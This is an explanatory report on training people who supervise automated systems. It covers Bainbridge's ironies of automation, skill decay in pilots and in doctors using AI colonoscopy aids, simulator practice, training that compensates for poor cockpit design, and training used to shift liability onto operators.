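# Training Human Operators of Automated Systems: Building Skill, Compensating for Poor Design and Transferring Liability

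## What operators of automated systems do, and why they are trained

An operator is a person who runs or supervises a technical system, as distinct from the people who designed it, made it or own it. Operators include airline pilots, control-room staff in power stations and refineries, missile crews, drivers of partly automated cars, and clinicians who check an AI system's reading of a scan. In all of these jobs, a machine now does much of what a person used to do. The operator mostly watches, and steps in when there is a situation the machine can't handle.

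Training is the usual answer to the difficulties of that arrangement, though the amount varies widely. Airline crews return to simulators throughout their careers, while car drivers often get no training. Many of the drivers studied in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) had pieced together an understanding of their cars from other users, news coverage and their own experiments. Training can give operators skill, make up for faults in the design, or make operators answerable when something goes wrong, and a single course can do all three.

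### Supervisory control

In manual control, an airline pilot continuously watches the instruments, moves the controls, sees how the aircraft responds and corrects. With the autopilot on, the pilot enters a heading and an altitude, then supervises the computer that holds them by reading the sensors and moving the control surfaces.

Engineers call this supervisory control. In the engineer Thomas Sheridan's standard definition, one or more people are "setting intermittent subgoals to a computer", which itself runs the continuous loop of sensing and correcting (quoted in Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024, *Human control of AI systems*). For example, a pilot gives the autopilot a new command every so often, while the autopilot adjusts the aircraft all the time.

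Sheridan broke the supervisor's work into five steps, which fit the airliner well:

1. Planning: the crew settle the route before departure.
2. Teaching: they program it into the flight computer.
3. Monitoring: they check that the aircraft is doing what they planned, and look for failures.
4. Intervening: they take control once the computer has reached its goal, or interrupt it in an emergency and set a new one.
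5. Learning: they use the experience to do better next time.

Supervisory control is between manual control and full automation. Under full automation, a person sets an initial goal and has no further part. De Winter and Hancock (2021) write in *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary* that full automation is still rare outside tightly bounded machines such as elevators and dishwashers. They trace the formal idea of supervisory control to remote space operations in the late 1960s. A radio signal takes about 20 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so nobody can steer a rover by watching it and correcting. Airline pilots face no such delay but have ended up in a similar position, working in what de Winter and Hancock call an "airborne office" and flying by hand for only a few hours a year.

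Some car drivers now have the same role. At Level 2 on the industry's scale of driving automation, the system handles steering and speed. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the driver must supervise the system at all times, judge when it is appropriate to use it, and immediately perform the whole driving task when needed. These duties are roughly those of a pilot, but the driver may have had no training in them.

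Lee and Seppelt point out in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that automation tends to remove simple physical tasks and leave mental ones that only appear simple, so organisations put less emphasis on training just as the job comes to need more. For example, the computer that manages an airliner's route reduces pilots' work during level cruise, when they already have little to do, but adds programming before landing, when they are busiest. One person interviewed about AI in healthcare for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* distinguished "how to use a device" from "how to supervise a system".

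### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of why supervising automated systems is hard is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It appeared after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where investigators found operator errors among the causes. According to Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for humans to be removed from such systems entirely. Bainbridge argued that trying to do so tends to produce the opposite of what its backers expect.

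Her argument begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient. The designer automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer can't work out how to automate. The designer doesn't choose these tasks to suit human abilities, and may give little thought to helping the operator perform them. But the designer is human too, and design errors can be a major source of trouble in operation.

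Two duties typically remain: to monitor the automatic system, and to take over if it fails.

Bainbridge cited research on vigilance going back to 1950, which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively monitor a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

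A deeper problem would remain even if the operator's attention never flagged. The company installed the automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, yet expects the operator to check that it is doing the job well, a task Bainbridge called impossible. When a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see what that judgement is worth as a check.

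Taking over is no easier. Manual operators in process plants would come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act at once has no time to do this. Skills also fade when people don't use them. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

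Bainbridge supported the argument with studies but did not test the whole of it in an experiment. Some direct evidence was already available. Strauch cites Wickens and Kessel, who found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one. But the ironies don't imply that automation makes a system more dangerous overall. De Winter and Hancock note that aviation has become much safer, even though human error is the primary cause of about 70% of its accidents. That percentage doesn't show that pilots err more than before, because the human share of accidents rises as mechanical failures disappear.

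Bainbridge also thought that some processes do not need a person standing by. If shutting a process down is simple and inexpensive, it should shut down automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If nobody can build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. The difficulty she describes is greatest with systems that cannot simply stop but leave a person some time to help, such as an aircraft in flight.

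Frequent alarms give operators practice in controlling and thinking about the process during their ordinary work, but operators of a plant that almost never needs them have to get that practice through training. Bainbridge wrote that it is "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. That investment may reduce the savings on skilled labour that some buyers expect from automation.

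Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. Written procedures cannot cover every case either, and she found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to supply intelligence.

Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited the paper by late 2016, and he judged that the problems it described were still unresolved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to people who oversee AI agents, software that carries out tasks with some independence. It argues that overseeing these agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

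### The basic terms

A mental model is an operator's working idea of what the automation does, why it does it and what it will do next. For example, pilots who expect their autopilot to level off at the altitude they entered can notice when it doesn't.

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Lee and Seppelt describe one that unfolded slowly on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship lost its satellite positioning signal and its navigation system switched to estimating position from speed and heading, while the electronic chart kept showing the ship on course. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours and discovered the error when the ship ran aground.

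Complacency means checking automation too little because it has been reliable. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, disregarded lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water.

Automation bias means accepting an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* cites a 2016 experiment in which every participant in a simulated fire followed a guide robot that had malfunctioned earlier, even though a safe exit was clearly marked.

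Writers don't always distinguish between these last two terms. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) defines automation bias as blind reliance without active monitoring, which many others would call complacency. The useful distinction is between monitoring too little and deferring too readily, because an operator can study a screen closely and still defer to it.

A takeover is the moment when a person takes back control from the automation, with or without a prompt from the system. For example, the autopilot may disconnect and sound a warning, or the pilot may dislike what the aircraft is doing and switch the autopilot off.

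### Training, instructions, warnings and licences

Companies call several different things "training". In the strict sense, training changes what a person knows or can do, usually through practice with feedback. Instructions specify what to do and what to avoid. A pilot's checklist, for example, is a set of instructions that a pilot can read aloud without understanding the aircraft. The two overlap in the classroom, but Bainbridge doubted that people taught theory without suitable practical exercises would understand or remember much of it.

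A warning informs the user of a hazard without removing it. Green observes in *Safety Hierarchy* that relying on warnings moves the responsibility for safety from the designer to the user, who has to avoid the hazard. If an instructor spends an hour reading warnings aloud, that hour may be recorded as training even though the operators gain no new skill.

A licence certifies that its holder met a standard when tested, so its value depends on that standard. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the plant's training programme met the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard and that its candidates scored above the national average in the licensing examinations. The training was still inadequate, and it contributed significantly to the seriousness of the accident. Examinations can also fall behind the equipment. Lee and Seppelt report that 75% of the items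 on a US Coast Guard examination for radar operators tested skills that newer radar had automated, while the examination neglected the skill of interpreting what that radar showed.

### Three purposes of training

One purpose of training is to build skill. For example, a crew practises in a simulator what to do when the autopilot disconnects in bad weather, and can then do something they could not do before, or do it faster and with fewer mistakes. Everyone openly acknowledges this purpose. Honeywell's *A New Training Strategy* (1997), written for the process control industry, defines the purpose of training as developing "task appropriate competencies".

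**Compensation for poor design.** Some training teaches operators to work around a design deficiency, which is a feature that predictably causes error or delay in ordinary competent users and that a feasible alternative design would avoid. Suppose one cockpit knob sets either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on a mode that the display shows only faintly, and competent pilots mix the two up. The airline adds a session that teaches them to check the mode before touching the knob. Pilots wouldn't need this session if the manufacturer separated the controls.

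People sometimes admit that they use training to compensate for poor design. Shields, Cavallaro and colleagues, in *Training and Education*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, write that designers should keep training requirements as light as possible, and that where design deficiencies exist, operators "must be trained to overcome or compensate for them". The safety engineer Trevor Kletz argued more firmly that, although better training is the obvious remedy for error, people should first see whether a change of design or method could remove the opportunity for it. Manufacturers have reason to be less open, because saying that a course compensates for a defect means admitting that the defect exists.

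**Transfer of liability.** Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. A short course might tell operators to watch the automation at every moment and be ready to intervene, then have them sign at the end. If nobody can keep up such a watch for a whole shift, the course does not make operators any more able to do it, but it gives the company a signed record that they knew it was their duty, which the company can produce after an accident.

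Those said to train operators in order to transfer liability seldom admit it, and most descriptions of the practice come from critics. Elish (2019) describes how accountability for accidents shifts from the automated parts of a system, and from the people who exercise control through those parts, to operators with limited knowledge. She calls an operator in that position a "moral crumple zone". Htin applies a similar phrase, "liability sponge", to the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The case shows that blame fell on the driver, but it does not establish that Uber designed the driver's training for that purpose, and Htin does not say so. The pattern is older than self-driving cars. Data & Society's *Praise the Machine! Punish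 the Human!* finds that the history of autopilot and cruise control shows a persistent focus on human responsibility, even as machines took over more of the action.

Companies rarely announce that they train operators to transfer liability, so an outsider has to infer it from what a course contains and how the company later uses the records. The inference is seldom clear-cut, because one session can serve several purposes. The session on the descent knob compensates for a bad control, but it also teaches pilots a check that may save their lives, and the attendance sheet they sign may appear in a lawsuit years later.

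## How training builds supervisory skill, and how the skill is lost

Training builds skill when it lastingly improves what a person can do at work as well as in the classroom. A pilot who handles an engine failure well at the end of a simulator session has improved. To find out whether the improvement lasts, an instructor has to test the pilot again months later, and only flying will show whether it carries over to the aircraft. Researchers often test people within hours of practice and in the same simulator, so much of the evidence on training doesn't show whether skills last or carry over to the job.

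### The learning curve

People get faster at a task as they practise it, with large gains early on and ever smaller ones later. De Winter and Hancock write that performance typically follows a power law:

time = b × N^a

Here N is the number of times the person has done the task, b is the predicted time for the first attempt, and a is a negative number that sets how steeply the time falls.

They illustrate the law with data that Seibel published in 1963. A participant rested ten fingers on ten keys, with one light for each key. Some of the lights came on, in any of 1,023 combinations, and the participant pressed the corresponding keys. This went on for 75,000 recorded trials. The formula fits most of the data well with b = 12.33 seconds and a = −0.32, which gives these times:

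| Trial | Time from the formula |
|---|---|
| 1,023 | 1.34 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.65 seconds |
| 40,000 | 0.42 seconds |
| 75,000 | 0.34 seconds |

With these values, each doubling of practice cuts the time by about a fifth, and halving the time takes roughly nine times as much practice. A thousand extra trials cut the time by about a quarter of a second for someone who has done 1,000, and by less than a hundredth of a second for someone who has done 20,000.

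The formula does not fit the earliest or latest trials. It implies that the first attempt took more than 12 seconds, but de Winter and Hancock put the starting time at about 1.2 seconds. It also predicts that the time would keep falling, but the participant levelled off at about 0.4 seconds after roughly 40,000 trials. De Winter and Hancock presume that the participant had reached physical limits, such as the speed at which nerves conduct signals.

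Crossman found a similar pattern in a cigar factory, where he timed ten machine operators in the 1950s. Operators who had made 3 million tobacco bunches worked about three times as fast as a beginner who had made 10,000. The machine limited their speed, because it took at least about four seconds to complete a bunch. Crossman compared different people rather than following the same ones over the years, so some of the difference may exist because slow workers left.

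People press keys and roll tobacco thousands of times and see the result at once, but the most important tasks in supervisory control offer neither that much practice nor such immediate feedback. An operator who takes over from the automation twice each working day will do so 400 times in about a year, while one who takes over twice a year would need 200 years. The formula also omits the time since the last attempt, so it doesn't account for forgetting, which matters a great deal when attempts are months apart.

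### Learning to take over

People improve at taking over from automation with practice. In *Take-over again*, Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2017) had 24 people each perform 18 takeovers in a driving simulator in Munich. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while the participant searched for the large circle among smaller ones on a tablet. About seven seconds before the car would have hit a stationary vehicle, two beeps, two vibrations in the seat, or both alerted the participant, who had to steer around it.

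The researchers wanted to compare the warning signals, but they also saw a learning effect. With successive takeovers, participants braked less often and less hard, and they reacted and changed lanes sooner. De Winter and Hancock interpret this as participants gradually learning that they didn't need to brake hard, because an immediate lane change was enough.

Much of the gain may come from a single experience. Petermeijer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 16 of 44 drivers braked the first time an emergency required it, and 36 of 44 braked the second time.

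It is less clear how much of this is lasting skill that carries over to the road. The experiment took about an hour, so it can't show whether the drivers would have done as well a month later. They also knew what was coming. A takeover request arrived every minute and a half to two minutes, always for the same reason, on a road with no other traffic in their direction. Nobody missed a request or hit the stationary car. On average, drivers touched the wheel or the brake within 1.6 to 1.8 seconds. Petermeijer and colleagues contrast their results with a study on real roads in which drivers took an average of 2.5 seconds to react to events they did not expect.

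### Why automation removes practice

Before automation, operators kept up their skills by doing their jobs. A pilot who flew by hand practised on every trip and needed no separate sessions. Automation removes this practice as a side effect, and the operator may not notice the loss until they have to take control.

Bainbridge described how operators in a process plant lose manual skill when they don't use it. Experienced manual operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with as few adjustments as possible. Inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Without practice, operators first lose the fine judgement of how far to move a control and when. A formerly skilled operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore perform like a beginner, and may set the process swinging.

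A rusty operator also has difficulty telling whether an odd response from the plant was caused by the original fault or by their own clumsy correction. Skilled operators can act on what they know the plant will do, but a rusty one has to make a change, wait, look at the result and correct again, which adds work when there is already a fault to handle.

Knowledge fades as well. Bainbridge noted that people retrieve things from long-term memory efficiently only if they retrieve them often, and compared unused knowledge of a plant to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. Operators also build this knowledge by trying things and seeing whether they work, which they can't do while a computer is in control.

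She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand. If so, a company might automate a plant, see no decline for years, and conclude that its training was sufficient. The decline would come when those operators retired and were replaced by people who had never controlled the process by hand.

### Skill decay in pilots

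The longest record of research on skill decay comes from aviation. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps they had done, picturing where the aircraft was, and recognising abnormal situations.

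Airline pilots fly constantly, but with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) examined whether flying with automation has the same effect as not flying. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation. For some of the flying, the researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft from point to point, so the pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts. The researchers also introduced three instrument failures and secretly disabled the system that would have warned of them.

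| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the course on arrival, by hand without guidance | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Keeping to the altitude on arrival, by hand without guidance | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
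| Leaving the assigned altitude because of a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots |
| Triggering the stall warning when airspeed readings were false | 15 of 16 pilots |

The pilots had lost little of their skill at flying by hand. Casner and colleagues found no significant difference between flying by hand and flying on autopilot during the arrival, the one phase that pilots flew both ways. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. Only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant navigational error. Nearly all of them remembered how to operate the beacon equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it.

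The instrument failures produced a similar result. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five never checked it against the other cockpit altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, half the pilots triggered the stall warning between four and 13 times.

Pilots also had some trouble when they shared control with the automation. While climbing away from an abandoned landing, they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by hand using the automation's guidance and let it control the thrust. They strayed from 2 of 32 when they did everything themselves.

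Casner and colleagues also interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight about 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, and 5% of the time when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigational errors, with a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for roughly 30% of the variation between pilots. The researchers suggest that pilots who follow the computer's work closely keep their navigation skills, while those who let it run lose them. The study had 16 pilots and did not experiment on attention itself, so the causation could also run the other way, since pilots who were never strong at navigation may find it less interesting to follow.

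The study has two other weaknesses as evidence of decay. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the loss from the pilots' accounts of their early training instead of measuring it. The pilots had also neglected some skills more than others. Eleven of the 16 said that they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to stay sharp, but none practised navigating by beacons. Manual control might therefore have survived because it is durable or because the pilots still used it. The 1971 study helps separate these explanations, because its pilots stopped all practice for four months and only their cognitive skills deteriorated much. Together the two studies make a good case that cognitive skills, which a supervisor needs most, fade sooner.

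### Skill decay in doctors who use AI

Medicine had almost no comparable evidence until recently. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some from four clinics in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

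In late 2021, the clinics began using an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. Because of a trial, the system was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were about 31% lower once the doctors had been working with AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

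With the AI on, the same clinics detected adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. A trial that compared only AI days with non-AI days would have shown an improvement, from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though the doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that a similar effect has inflated the apparent benefit of AI in earlier trials.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so other factors may have contributed to the result. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record, and the doctors may have been more hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how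 long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when most of the searching happens. The clinics with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if some of their early success had been luck. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, seems about right in treating the Polish result as an early signal and listing seasonal variation among the other possible explanations.

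Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise adenomas after 28 years of experience, and the pilots in the 1971 study kept their well-learned perceptual skills through four months without flying. Budzyń and colleagues assume that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors could still recognise an adenoma but were searching less carefully, and refresher courses in recognising adenomas would do little to help them.

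Other studies reach different conclusions, partly because they measure different things. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared only six doctors, some of whom had learned with AI and some without, and found that AI in initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. AI could help beginners by showing them what to look for and still make experts less attentive.

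A much larger study measured performance with AI available, using more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, 42 with AI devices and 97 without. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection rose significantly with AI, whatever the doctor's level of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a paper based on Norway's national endoscopy registry, notes that other studies of routine practice have questioned that benefit. If the American result holds, patients gain as long as the AI is working, even if doctors become worse without it. A hospital would then have to decide how much it is worth to keep doctors able to work without AI, which depends on how often they will have to.

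Yuichi Mori, one of the Polish study's researchers, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

### Practising for failures that almost never happen

The simplest way to keep a skill is to use it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If this is "laughable", she wrote, the company must provide practice in a simulator. Many airlines follow a version of her first suggestion by letting pilots switch off some of the automation on ordinary flights.

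Which skills pilots practice depends on which systems they switch off. A pilot can turn off the autopilot but keep the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. The pilot then practices handling the controls, but a computer still calculates which way to steer. Casner and colleagues concluded that this probably isn't enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. For navigation and diagnosis, they suggest more frequent practice in flight or in recurrent training, and cite evidence that simulators running on ordinary computers may be good enough.

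Bainbridge also thought that the right simulator depends on the skill being taught. A very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process. Still pictures of a control panel can teach operators to recognise some faults, if each fault produces a distinctive steady pattern and the operator has time to wait for it to settle. If the operator has to spot a fault from the way readings change, the simulator has to show them changing. To learn fast and accurate reactions, operators need an expensive simulator that closely resembles the real plant. With frequent practice in such a simulator, operators can learn a few responses so thoroughly that they can stabilise the plant almost without thinking, which gives them time to work out what has happened.

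No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has imagined. Engineers may also be unable to program faults that they have foreseen but never observed, because they don't know how the plant would behave. If they guess wrong, operators could learn to expect something that won't happen.

Trainers can partly prepare operators for unexpected faults by using faults that the trainer knows and the trainee does not. Airline pilots, however, have often known which emergency was coming and practised it in the same form each time, because regulators require standardised checks. In the NASA experiment, seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training, but they handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots' practice may have covered only a few familiar failures.

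Landman and colleagues tested the alternative in 2018, in a flight simulator at Delft in the Netherlands. Twenty airline pilots practised in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft that most of them did not usually fly. All practised the same types of engine and rudder failure for about half an hour. Ten knew in advance what would fail and repeated each failure several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the type of failure, its timing, the side of the aircraft it affected and the wind all kept changing.

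Then all 20 pilots faced a situation they had not practised. On take-off from a different airport, one engine slowly lost most of its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots whose practice had been unpredictable landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten whose practice had been predictable. Four of the other eight in the predictable group lost control in the air. At low speed, when too much power in the good engine would roll the aircraft over, the predictable group used 56% of full throttle on average, compared with 19% for the unpredictable group.

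That is a large difference for half an hour of practice. An instructor watching the sessions might have predicted the opposite, because the pilots who didn't know what was coming took longer to identify the failures. Smooth practice can be a poor sign if the pilot is just repeating the last answer.

However, the pilots who had trained unpredictably had no significant advantage on a failure unrelated to their practice. Before the main test, both groups also faced an airspeed indicator that gradually read too low. The pilots who had trained unpredictably took 118 seconds on average to name the problem and the others took 136, a gap that could easily be chance in groups this small. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how an aircraft behaves when thrust is uneven, but it did not make them measurably better at handling surprises in general. The experimenters also tested everyone soon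 after practice, so the study did not measure how long the advantage lasts.

### How often to practise

Aviation rules reflect the finding that skills fade at different speeds. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots in the United States can go almost two years without flying and still legally fly alone when they can navigate by sight. They can be inactive for six months at most if they want to fly by instruments, which demands more thought.

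Even six months looks long, since the 1971 study found a significant loss after four months. A regulator can't work out the right interval from that study, because the researchers tested the pilots at only one point, and the loss might have happened in the third month or in the first two weeks.

A bigger difficulty is that such a rule can count the wrong thing. The pilots in the NASA experiment had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, but none of those hours included navigating by beacons. An organisation that wants to maintain a skill its automation has taken over has to count how often people use that skill, rather than their hours on duty. For example, a hospital could count the colonoscopies each doctor performs without AI and track the detection rate in those separately.

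### When training does not transfer

Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on how well a person does another. De Winter and Hancock warn that what people learn for one task can easily fail to transfer, citing driver training and aviation as areas where this is a problem. In a simple example they give, people who practise a particular intelligence test score better on it without becoming more intelligent. Likewise, the Delft pilots' practice with engines and rudders did not measurably help them with a faulty airspeed indicator.

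Negative transfer is worse, because the earlier learning interferes with the new task. Suppose a pilot has spent years in an aircraft where pushing a lever forward extends the flaps, and then moves to one where it retracts them. Under pressure, the pilot may push the lever the wrong way, a mistake that a pilot who had never flown the old aircraft might not make.

The takeover experiment in Munich shows how strong an old habit can be. Some warnings came from only one side, but participants passed the stationary car on the left in 340 of 376 takeovers, regardless of the side the warning came from. German law forbids overtaking on the right on motorways, and most participants never noticed that the warnings had a direction. The habit did no harm because both neighbouring lanes were empty.

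The same experiment could also have created a bad habit. Over 18 takeovers, its participants learned to brake less and change lanes immediately. This is efficient on an empty road, but in traffic a driver who does it may steer into another car, when braking would have given them time to look. To teach drivers to check before steering, a trainer would have to put traffic in the left lane on some runs but not others, without telling the drivers which.

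## Training used to make up for poor design

Compensatory training teaches operators things they would not need to learn if someone fixed a known design flaw. For example, a pilot who has to relearn a flap lever that moves the opposite way needs the extra practice only because two manufacturers chose different directions.

Such a lesson can still make pilots safer, but as long as the lever stays as it is, every new pilot needs the lesson, and the airline depends on all of them remembering it under pressure.

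### The test for compensatory training

A lesson compensates for poor design if a feasible better design would make it unnecessary. The better design has to be feasible because an engineer with unlimited money might automate almost anything, and then every lesson would count as compensation. The best evidence that a design is feasible is that another manufacturer already sells it.

*A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes an Airbus A300 that levelled off during its descent near the Florida coast, slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed the pilots had last set, and stalled. The crew apparently believed that the autothrottle, which adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed, was still working. It had disconnected, and the only signs were that a green label had turned amber and a lit button had gone dark. Other aircraft already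 had flashing displays, some with sound, that continued until the crew cancelled them. Training A300 pilots to keep checking the label's colour would therefore compensate for poor design.

Training pilots to fly by hand mostly builds a real skill. Autopilots disconnect, sometimes because they can't handle the conditions, and nobody builds an airliner that never hands control back to the pilot. But a course in hand flying can also include parts that make up for poor design. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 lost power in one of its right-hand engines. The autopilot held the right wing up by steering left, and Sheridan and Nadler report that the only signs of this were a turned control wheel, a sideslip and falling speed. The pilot was busy diagnosing the engine and missed them. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the right wing dropped and the aircraft dived. The pilot regained control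 at 9,500 feet.

Pilots would need to know how to recover from such a dive however the cockpit was designed, but they need to watch the control wheel for signs that the autopilot is having difficulty only because nothing else shows it. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, propose displays that show when automation is having trouble or nearing its limits. They admit that such displays are difficult to design, since a signal that sounds too often becomes a nuisance, so they were less clearly feasible than a better autothrottle alert.

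When a pilot selects one function, the autopilot may change a different one without alerting the pilot, because of its internal logic or something its sensors detected. Woods and Sarter call these indirect mode changes and identify them as a major factor in breakdowns between pilots and automation. Trainers can have pilots memorise a list of them.

Much of that list compensates for poor design. Woods and Sarter found that pilots and airlines differed in which modes they used, and that modes with the same purpose had different names on different aircraft. Manufacturers could remove some modes and make changes in the others easier to notice. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes a study in which Vakil and Hansman counted the independent paths through the automation's logic in four Boeing models and surveyed 93 pilots. The mode transitions with extremely high counts were the ones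 pilots found troublesome, which suggests that the trouble comes largely from the logic and not from careless pilots.

Some automatic changes should stay, such as one that protects the aircraft when its speed falls dangerously low. Pilots have to understand this protection even if the display announces it perfectly, but they shouldn't have to remember a change that the display could have shown them.

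*Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993) reprints a pilot's report of an incident that could be addressed by either training or better design. During an approach to Atlanta, the captain turned a knob to set the heading the crew would need if they abandoned the landing. Without noticing, he also pushed it in far enough to engage a different mode. The aircraft stopped following the runway's radio beam and drifted towards the parallel approach path. The pilot who reported the incident advised colleagues to choose a map setting that makes such drift easier to see, which trainers could teach. The pilot also wrote that aircraft shouldn't have knobs with several functions, and removing them would make this training unnecessary.

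Operators most clearly compensate for poor design when they have to remember that a display is misleading. Older altimeters had three hands, like a clock, and pilots could misread them by 10,000 feet. Wiener credits the near-complete replacement of these instruments with eliminating that error. One pilot who still had a three-hand altimeter levelled off when it showed 9,000 feet but the aircraft was at 10,000, because the pressure setting was wrong. The pilot had been checking only the hundreds hand before take-off, and decided to check the thousands hand too. A clearer display would make that extra check unnecessary, although pilots would still have to enter the right pressure.

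The descent knob in this report's opening example resembles a real one. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. According to Gawron, the crew had set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees, and the two displays looked very similar. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with four digits, but until then instructors could only tell pilots to double-check it.

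### How a design fault becomes a lesson

Manufacturers often discover these faults late. Wiener regretted that many improvements to cockpit hardware came only after an accident. US certification rules at the time required a systematic analysis of human factors only for workload, to check that the crew was large enough, so nobody had to work out what mistakes a proposed cockpit was likely to cause. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added a requirement to design for crew error, but many older designs are still flying.

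By the time an airline notices a problem, it may have hundreds of aircraft to change. Wiener describes an airline whose DC-9s, acquired through mergers and purchases, had altitude alerters of eight different models or in eight different places. It eventually paid a large sum to make the cockpits alike. Another airline had seven DC-9s that were limited to 215 knots with the landing gear down, while the limit for its other DC-9s was 270. Pilots put up their own reminders, and in one aircraft somebody had written the lower limit in Roman numerals, "CCXV", on the instrument panel in inch-high letters.

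A bulletin or an extra hour of training costs far less than a new instrument panel, and an airline can introduce it within days. Such a fix can also look sufficient. Woods and Sarter point out that an accident usually involves many small events, and that changing any one of them might have prevented it. An investigator who looks at each event in isolation can recommend a small fix, such as a revised checklist, a reminder of how a function behaves or remedial training. Woods and Sarter accept that these fixes may help a little, but argue that they do not reduce the underlying complexity.

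The two researchers drew on years of simulator studies, surveys and incident reports, and on conversations with pilots, airlines and manufacturers. In their paper, they paraphrased remarks from training managers. One complained that manufacturers were building systems that took more time to learn than airlines had for training. Another said, "The most important thing to learn is when to click it off." Others had dealt with a problem by writing a policy or by not using the feature at all.

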